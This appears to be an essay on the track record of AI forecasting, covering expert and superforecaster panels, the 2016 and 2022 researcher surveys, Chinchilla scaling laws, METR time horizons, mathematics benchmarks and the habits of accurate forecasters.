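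Over three years, 11% growth multiplies spending by about 1.4, while 91.4% growth multiplies it by 7. Someone who expects the smaller figure will expect less from future models. The experts in this table include specialists in other risks, so the table is weaker evidence about AI experts than the benchmark results are. Epoch's figures were also estimates, so we can't be sure from them how wrong anyone was.

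Even forecasters with good records seem to have less of an advantage on AI than on other topics. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes an analysis by Vasco Grilo, a Metaculus user, of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site. Grilo compared the site's combined forecasts with a simple formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. The site beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Alexander notes that the AI questions may simply have been harder.

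### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started its second comparison in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Most of the superforecasters had earned the title in the US intelligence community's tournament. The experts are a broader group than AI researchers and include highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, policy specialists and prominent economists.

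Panellists spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their reasoning in writing. About 47% of superforecasters' explanations run to more than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. Sarma and colleagues think surveying the same people repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise and show who responds best to new evidence.

In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. There were few clear differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. This is surprising if technical knowledge matters a lot, since computer scientists presumably know more than economists about how models improve. But the economists on the panel may follow AI closely, and everyone can read about the same results.

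Individual experts still disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues asked them for ranges as well as single numbers, and attributed about 49% of the total variation in the forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between people. Anyone who consults only one expert may therefore get a very different answer from the panel's.

One early question asked panellists to forecast which of three scenarios for AI progress the panel would choose in 2030 as the best description of the world, but the institute reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. The two can differ, because someone who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after criticism by a writer called titotal, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

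### Two forecasts that events soon overtook

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Every model had scored zero on those hard problems in the spring. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing on 20 December, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030.

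The score came from a small set of problems, 15 according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. On that count, GPT-5.2 solved five and the median expert had expected about two. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem independently, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time, so luck could explain some of the result, but probably not all. The question also counts the best score, so luck can only raise the answer.

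The same reader thought the score exaggerated the improvement. When the survey began, each of the top four models had solved one problem, but together they had solved three, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had. A forecaster who checked which problems the models had solved would have started from 20%, rather than the 7% each model had scored alone, and been much less surprised.

The panel probably also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on its original problems by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90%. GPT-6 Astra has since saturated the benchmark's harder fourth tier, so a score below 75% on the easier original problems would be surprising.

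We can't tell from these results whether superforecasters or experts did better. On the programming question, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030, but the institute's summary doesn't give their forecast for 2026. The summary does show that some people on a panel can expect much faster progress than the panel's median.

### Superforecasters raise their estimates

The panel's survey of April and May 2026 included a question on when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

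The panel also predicted the longest tasks AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The best system could manage tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies that task length would double about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 therefore requires some slowdown, and the experts' answer of 2030 requires a much larger one, with each doubling after 2026 taking about three years. The experts' two medians may come from different people, so individual experts may not have contradicted themselves.

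On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model's figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress that the panel expected over eight months had already happened.

Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's wider effects more than experts had. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The table gives average expected levels for people who answered both times:

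| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters may have responded more to the evidence. They also started lower, so they had further to move if both groups were approaching the same answer, and they could read the experts' earlier forecasts. Nobody will know until much later whose estimates of AI's effects were better, so the size of a revision isn't evidence of accuracy.

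The 2022 tournament compared superforecasters with AI specialists, while the panel's median expert is drawn from a group that includes economists and policy specialists. The superforecasters' move past the experts on the eight-hour question therefore doesn't directly reverse the 2022 result.

People close to the technology also forecast better in a more recent comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually made sense to expect it in six to 18 months.

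Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, so he has a reason to welcome this conclusion, though he says he underestimated progress too. The 18 months he chose were also a period of rapid progress, when people who always predict rapid progress would look good whether or not they could have recognised a slowdown.

### What AI researchers predicted in 2016

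The best evidence of how well AI researchers forecast over a longer period comes from a survey that Katja Grace, John Salvatier and others ran in 2016. Its 352 "experts" were AI researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Each answered a random selection of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

The survey paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives two reasons to hope that AI researchers would do better than Tetlock's political experts. Progress in technology is often regular over long periods even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and a survey can combine many people's forecasts.

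The survey asked when 32 tasks would be "feasible" with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. In a blog post, Patrick Levermore (2023) checked which tasks AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years later. To allow for the extra year, he used the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. His table gives this breakdown:

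| Researchers' median probability | Milestones | Met |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |

The researchers were about right on the overall speed of progress. They had expected about nine milestones to be met, and Levermore judged that ten had been. Their Brier score was 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or two-thirds as long (0.29).

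The researchers were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone the same 9-in-32 chance, based only on their total, would have scored 0.216, almost as good as their own score. Levermore also shuffled their forecasts at random between milestones and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would progress fastest. But shuffled forecasts are easier to beat than a constant one, because shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong milestones. Levermore also treated every probability from 10% to 49% as 10%, which made the researchers' score worse than it should have been.

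The score also depends on disputed judgements. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, readers disagreed with Levermore about several milestones:

- A DeepMind program had beaten 99.8% of people at the video game StarCraft, but not the very best. Levermore first counted this as a success and then changed his mind.
- One milestone asked for a program that writes a sorting algorithm when given only a description and some examples. AI could write one, but it had seen the algorithm in its training data. Levermore counted it anyway.
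- Levermore found no good evidence of AI writing a high-school essay that would get high marks, while others thought it clearly could. Counting this milestone would have worsened the researchers' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Assessments of the Atari milestones also differ. *Atari early* counts one as reached well before the researchers' median date, while Levermore and Alexander both marked them all as unmet.

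### The same survey six years later

Alexander graded the milestones separately, comparing each with the year by which the median researcher expected a 50% chance. He counted six dates that were too early and six that were too late. He then did the same for a new survey from summer 2022, which asked a mostly different group of researchers the same questions. These are some of the results:

| Milestone | 2016 survey's median | 2022 survey's median | Year met, according to Alexander |
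|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not met |
| Beat the best people at StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not met |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write a simple sorting program in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
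| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |

The 2016 group expected physical tasks and games too soon and language tasks too late. Their forecast for Angry Birds, a game about firing birds from a catapult, was the most clearly too early. But a commenter on Levermore's scoring suggested that no lab had seriously tried the task, in which case it might have been feasible in the survey's sense.

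Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 group's median dates and none came later. That count makes the group look far worse, but it isn't evidence of bias on its own, because no milestone could yet have been late. Alexander was writing about a year after the survey, and the earliest median date was 2024.

More troubling, eight of the nine milestones were reached at a time the researchers had given less than a 10% chance. The researchers even gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as winning at poker, perhaps because they assumed there was some catch in the question. But Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT, when it was released about three months after the survey, met five other milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

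Alexander suggests that many of them picked a number of years that sounded suitable for an easy, medium or hard problem. "About six years" would then have been an excellent answer in 2016 and a terrible one in 2022. As evidence, he found that the median milestone's expected date was three years later in the second survey than in the first. If respondents had learned nothing relevant between the surveys, well-considered dates should have stayed the same, while dates based on a fixed number of years would have been six years later.

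Two expected dates in mathematics, by contrast, became much earlier. The date for matching the top entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving theorems worthy of a leading journal moved from 2066 to 2037. So the researchers weren't simply repeating the same number of years for everything. But researchers who had published at a leading conference didn't necessarily know what systems outside their specialty could already do, and on several questions that knowledge would have improved their forecasts more than any view about the future.

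## Whether knowledge of scaling laws improves forecasts

The AI researchers who answered the 2022 survey gave future dates for things AI could already do. Trend forecasters are less likely to make that mistake, because they start by measuring what current systems can do. Many of them also study scaling laws, which predict a language model's error from the resources used to train it.

Knowing these trends could help a forecaster expect change instead of assuming that AI will stay much as it is. It could also help her estimate roughly when AI will reach a given level. Some people expect it to show when progress is about to speed up or slow down, too. The record supports the claim about expecting change fairly well, but it supports the claims about dates and turning points much less.

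### What the scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. They then fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, averaged over many tokens. For example, if a model gives the correct token a probability of 14%, its loss on that token is 1.97. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

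- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can be sure how a piece of text will continue.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants that other researchers later corrected, its predicted loss is

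1.8172 + 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 trillion)^0.3658
= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs 100 times as much computation. Its predicted loss is 1.886, which means it would typically give the correct next token a probability of 15.2%, up from 13.9% for the smaller model. An infinitely large model with unlimited data would reach only 16.2%.

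The scaling-law formula does not predict which tasks a larger model can do. It also contains no dates, since the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) depend on what developers decide to build and when.

A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained with about as much computing power as Chinchilla but on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 2.000, just 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

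Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original constants were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The last two rows of this table are calculated from each set of constants.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
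| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss with 100 times the computing power | 1.806 | 1.886 |

The original team's fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone raised the data term by about 13% for a typical amount of data. The original fit put the optimum at about 70 tokens per parameter, a sign of trouble because Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The corrected fit puts it at about 20.

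The original constants overstate the benefit of 100 times more computing power by about 30%. Readers could not have known this from the narrow uncertainty ranges reported. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that ranges that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

Even a good fit becomes less reliable further from the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when the formula was fitted to smaller training runs and used to predict larger ones, its predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew.

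### From loss to a benchmark score

A benchmark score can jump while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps and the grader checks only the final answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about 12% of such problems. At 95% it will solve 36%, and at 99% it will solve 82%. Someone who watches only the score may think the model's mathematical ability improved suddenly.

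In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a forecaster could extrapolate scores from the loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend, or fell as models got better at predicting text.

Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. On a test of common sense, scores improved steadily for one research group's models but went up and down for another's. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Lourie and colleagues caution that their data came from only two projects, and that better techniques may make scores easier to predict.

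Other results are much more encouraging. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55%. They grouped tasks that improve in similar ways as compute grows, predicted scores for the groups that followed a regular pattern, and used those predictions to estimate the full score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula can predict benchmark accuracy from training compute without first estimating the loss.

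*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's scores from its earlier results. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. Both errors mean little without the no-change rule's error on the same tasks, since a score that hardly changes is easy to predict.

These results don't necessarily contradict Lourie and colleagues, because an average over many tasks is easier to predict than a single task. The studies also differ in how much they hold fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, describes evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they are trained on the same data. A company making a larger version of its own model can keep the data fixed, but someone outside the company forecasting AI three years ahead has to expect developers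 to change it.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to what forecasters need. It estimates the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of initial training, after they have refined the model for particular uses. On new data, these estimated limits had a calibration error of only 2.2%. A forecaster could use them for next year's models, but would still have to guess whether better methods will raise them.

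Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the best scores, which keeps forecasts below 100%. For MMLU in 2026, a straight line gave an impossible 107%, but an S-shaped curve through the same two scores gives about 94%.

### From spending to a better model

To predict when any of this will happen, a forecaster also has to predict how much computing power developers will have. That depends on their spending and how much computing power each dollar buys. If spending triples in a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much, the total becomes 4.2 times as large. Developers divide this computing power among training, experiments and running models for customers, and they rarely publish the shares.

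Better training methods add further uncertainty. A method that reaches the same result with half the computing power is as useful as doubling the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms provide a gain of 1.6 to 4.5 times a year. Combined with the four- to sixfold yearly growth in training compute, this gives growth of 6.4 to 27 times a year. Over three years, the low figure compounds to about 260 times and the high one to almost 20,000. Two people who accept the same published estimates can therefore disagree by a factor of 75 about how much effective computing power developers will have.

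Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't cover some new methods. It describes only the initial training on text, so nobody could have used it to predict how much o1 would gain on Codeforces from learning to reason at length.

### Extrapolating time horizons

METR, the organisation that ran the trial with software developers, avoids most of these steps by measuring how long a task AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long each one takes them. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to their results:

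chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and h is the AI system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The constant β, which is unrelated to the β in the scaling law, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is 4 hours, the system has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task.

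The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The people start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but an experienced employee might need less.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the trend with more tasks, and gives a doubling time that depends heavily on which models one includes. It also gives GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 182 days later. With a doubling time of 131 days, 182 days is 1.39 doublings, which would multiply the horizon by 2.62 and bring it to 561 minutes,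 or 9.3 hours. The same calculation for all three periods gives:

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6.8 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 9.3 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 14.7 hours |

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at just under 12 hours, between the two faster forecasts. But no one could have made these exact forecasts in August 2025, because METR calculated the doubling times in January 2026, using models released after GPT-5. METR had also originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at only 138 minutes, before it changed the set of tasks. Extending that estimate with a seven-month doubling time gives about 4.4 hours, just over a third of the horizon METR measured for Opus 4.6.

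The result is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a curve-fitting mistake had changed the curve's slope and inflated recent models' time horizons. Correcting the mistake lowered those horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes this correction but the 214-minute figure for GPT-5 does not, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

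Other reasonable choices would change which forecast looks best. Claude Opus 4.6 did particularly well on a few tasks that METR had made public. Without the public tasks, its horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the forecast from the slowest trend. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

The horizon falls to 9 hours if we count the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Better results on these tasks lower the horizon because the curve no longer has to fit failures on easy tasks, so it can drop more steeply on hard ones.

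METR also had few long tasks to measure with. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a researcher who co-wrote the original paper says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

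The choice of trend matters even more over a longer period. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending the three trends from there to the end of 2026, about 400 days, gives horizons of 22, 44 and 120 hours.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she recalls that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She wasn't sure whether progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. After seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed over 100.

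Cotra knew the time-horizon data as well as almost anyone, but she still had to judge how much weight to give the recent past. The trend since 2024 would have given her a forecast close to her later guess. She had a good reason not to rely on it alone, because a few unusual models can more easily distort a trend fitted to only two years of data.

It may be impossible to tell which of these forecasts was right. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. That November it published an update with much longer tasks, and the update's title describes AI abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

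A steady doubling time for AI time horizons may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But AI systems passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of early 2025, which may have made recent progress look faster than it was.

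The date when AI reaches a certain horizon also differs from the date when it can do ordinary work of that length, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research work. He argues that the length of research task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest.

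METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgement. AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff didn't find any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone could forecast METR's measurements perfectly and still be wrong by years about when AI will do a researcher's job.

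### Two forecasts about mathematics

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on each of four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (*AI forecasting one year in*, 2022). One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems, on which the best score was then about 7%.

According to *AI's bewildering rate of change*, the forecasters predicted that AI would score 12.7% on one benchmark in June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. They had not expected it to reach 52% until 2025. On two of the four benchmarks, the 2022 result fell outside the range they had given a 90% probability.

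These forecasters did expect improvement, and they still beat Steinhardt, who knew far more about machine learning than most people. When he saw their forecast of 52% for 2025, he was surprised it was so high and wasn't sure his own range would have included even 50%. Eli Lifland, now one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, also published predictions, and the MATH result fell even further outside his range than outside the group's.

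Knowing about scaling laws would not have given the forecasters the right number. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula came out seven months after the forecasts. Researchers already knew that larger models had lower loss, but they could not reliably convert that into a score on MATH, where AI was still getting almost every problem wrong. Besides making the model bigger, Google trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Someone who knew about scaling could reasonably have expected a score well above 7%, but not a gain of 43 points in less than a year.

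Steinhardt then published his own forecasts of 2023 results on MATH and MMLU, which he evaluates in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). This time the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so both were close to what he expected. Two results are too few to show that he had become a good forecaster, but he had corrected his tendency to expect too little.

Simple trend lines also correct the tendency to expect too little change, and individual forecasters failed to beat them in the 2022 tournament. This is the best support for using knowledge of trends, which helps most when people have been slow to notice how fast something is changing. Where progress disappoints, as with hydrogen and carbon capture, expecting more change would make a forecast worse.

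Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of AI, also underestimated progress in mathematics. Christiano expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. In early 2022 they looked for a question on which this disagreement would lead to different forecasts, and chose whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%.

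In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold medal-level score on the International Math Olympiad. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, according to the company's statement in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

If we score Christiano at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%, their Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.71, both very poor. Christiano had agreed to give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if AI succeeded. A bit is a factor of two, which matches the ratio between their probabilities. But one event that both considered unlikely is weak evidence that progress generally comes in jumps.

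Christiano's forecast was almost the same as the 8.6% that AI experts gave later that year, and better than the superforecasters' 2.3%. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explains that he first said less than 4%, and raised his estimate after looking at actual problems and the scores needed for a medal, both of which a mathematics competitor could have told him about.

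### Whether trend forecasters see changes coming

In late 2024, news reports claimed that making models larger was bringing smaller improvements than before. Some people concluded that AI progress in general was stalling.

Scaling laws had always predicted smaller gains from each successive increase in computing power. In the corrected formula, giving Chinchilla 100 times more computing power lowers its loss by 0.088, but the next hundredfold increase lowers it by only 0.039. Slower gains from initial training were therefore consistent with these laws. The forecasting error was to assume that only initial training could improve a model.

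OpenAI announced o3 that December. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, it scored 25% on FrontierMath, where the best previous score was about 2%, and 72% on a test of real software problems, up from 55% at the start of the month. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from using more computing power when answering, neither of which is in the formula.

People familiar with the trends were also surprised. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, wrote that the FrontierMath result was far better than his team had expected so soon. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected that result to take more than a year. A month earlier, the newsletter's author had refused to bet against further progress, but he too had expected it to slow.

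OpenAI had released an early version of o1 in September, so forecasters had some warning that a new approach was working, but they lacked evidence of how much progress it would bring. A forecaster who knows that a method exists has a reason to widen her range of predictions. She may have no basis for choosing a new rate of progress until several models have used the method.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses the same kind of reasoning to try to predict the next change in growth. Time horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were growing about tenfold a year when the post was written. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. Developers can increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power only while that share is small.

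The argument is sensible, but the latest evidence is against it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, so a forecast based only on computing power would have missed the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

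Many specialists did not foresee how much AI would speed up progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasters call this much acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up either.

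Some of them had still understood what might happen. Kokotajlo and others described AI speeding up AI research in their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that, by METR's estimate, the real acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo and the others had a good theory of why progress might accelerate, but they had since come to expect the acceleration later than it seems to have arrived.

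METR's estimate may also be wrong. It relies on tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't properly check the result.

The missing data would have been a problem for forecasters too. Zvi notes that someone looking only at the released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released, which nobody outside the company could have plotted.

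## What accurate forecasters of AI do differently

Steinhardt and Cotra both knew about trends, but Steinhardt still underestimated how well AI would do on MATH, and Cotra decided within weeks that her time-horizon forecast was much too low. Psychologists have studied what else sets accurate forecasters apart, mostly with questions about world politics. Many of the habits they found probably help with AI too. Changing one's mind in small steps is harder to apply to AI, because some measures of AI double several times a year.

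### What good forecasters have in common

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years of the Good Judgment Project. Before each year's forecasting, the volunteers took psychological and political knowledge tests. The study then examined which traits and habits went with low Brier scores, after adjusting for question difficulty. A negative correlation in the table means that people with more of the trait made smaller errors.

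| Trait, condition or habit | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Spotting patterns in shapes (a reasoning test) | −0.23 |
| Knowledge of current affairs (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Open-minded thinking (a questionnaire) | −0.10 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before making a forecast | −0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |

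Based on squared correlations, the reasoning test accounts for about 5% of the differences in accuracy, and the number of forecasts per question for about 24%. All these traits and habits together account for about 41%. The volunteers were already an able group, which probably makes reasoning ability look less important than it would in the general population.

People made only 1.58 forecasts per question on average, so they often didn't update their first forecast. Those who did had newer information. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared, while the other links remained strong. Much of the benefit of updating may therefore come simply from reading the latest news.

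Volunteers also said whether they were more like foxes or hedgehogs, but their answers did not reliably predict their accuracy. Asking AI forecasters whether they are open-minded is therefore unlikely to reveal much about their accuracy.

Practice seems to help. The correlation between reasoning test scores and Brier scores weakened from −0.22 over the first 50 questions to −0.10 over the last 50, as it would if experience partly made up for lower ability. The volunteers answered 121 questions on average and saw their scores throughout. Questions about AI can provide similar practice, and Metaculus had resolved 152 of them by mid-2023, according to Prieto.

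Satopää and colleagues (2021) split gains in accuracy into those from less noise (random scatter in a forecaster's judgements), less bias (a tendency to err in one direction) and the use of more information. Reading questions carefully and averaging several forecasts should reduce noise on any topic, including AI. But in the 2022 tournament, both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on the benchmarks. They needed more information about AI or a correction for their bias, and less noise would not have helped them much.

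### Small updates and fast growth

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) looked at how people changed their forecasts across all four years of the Good Judgment Project, using over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. One of its measures was the average size of a person's updates. For example, someone who gives Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing power by a certain date, then 45%, then 9%, has made updates of 20 and 36 points, or 28 on average.

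The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The least skilled tended to repeat their first forecast or to make rare, large changes. According to Scientific American, the researchers randomly gave about half of the participants an hour of training, which led them to update more often and in smaller steps, and they became more accurate.

Small updates suit many questions about politics, because the chance that an event will happen before a deadline falls gradually as time passes without it. Suppose a leader has a 25% chance of losing power within a year, and the risk is the same every month. If the leader is still in power after six months, the chance for the rest of the year is 1 − √0.75, or about 13%. An accurate forecaster would therefore lower her estimate by about two percentage points a month.

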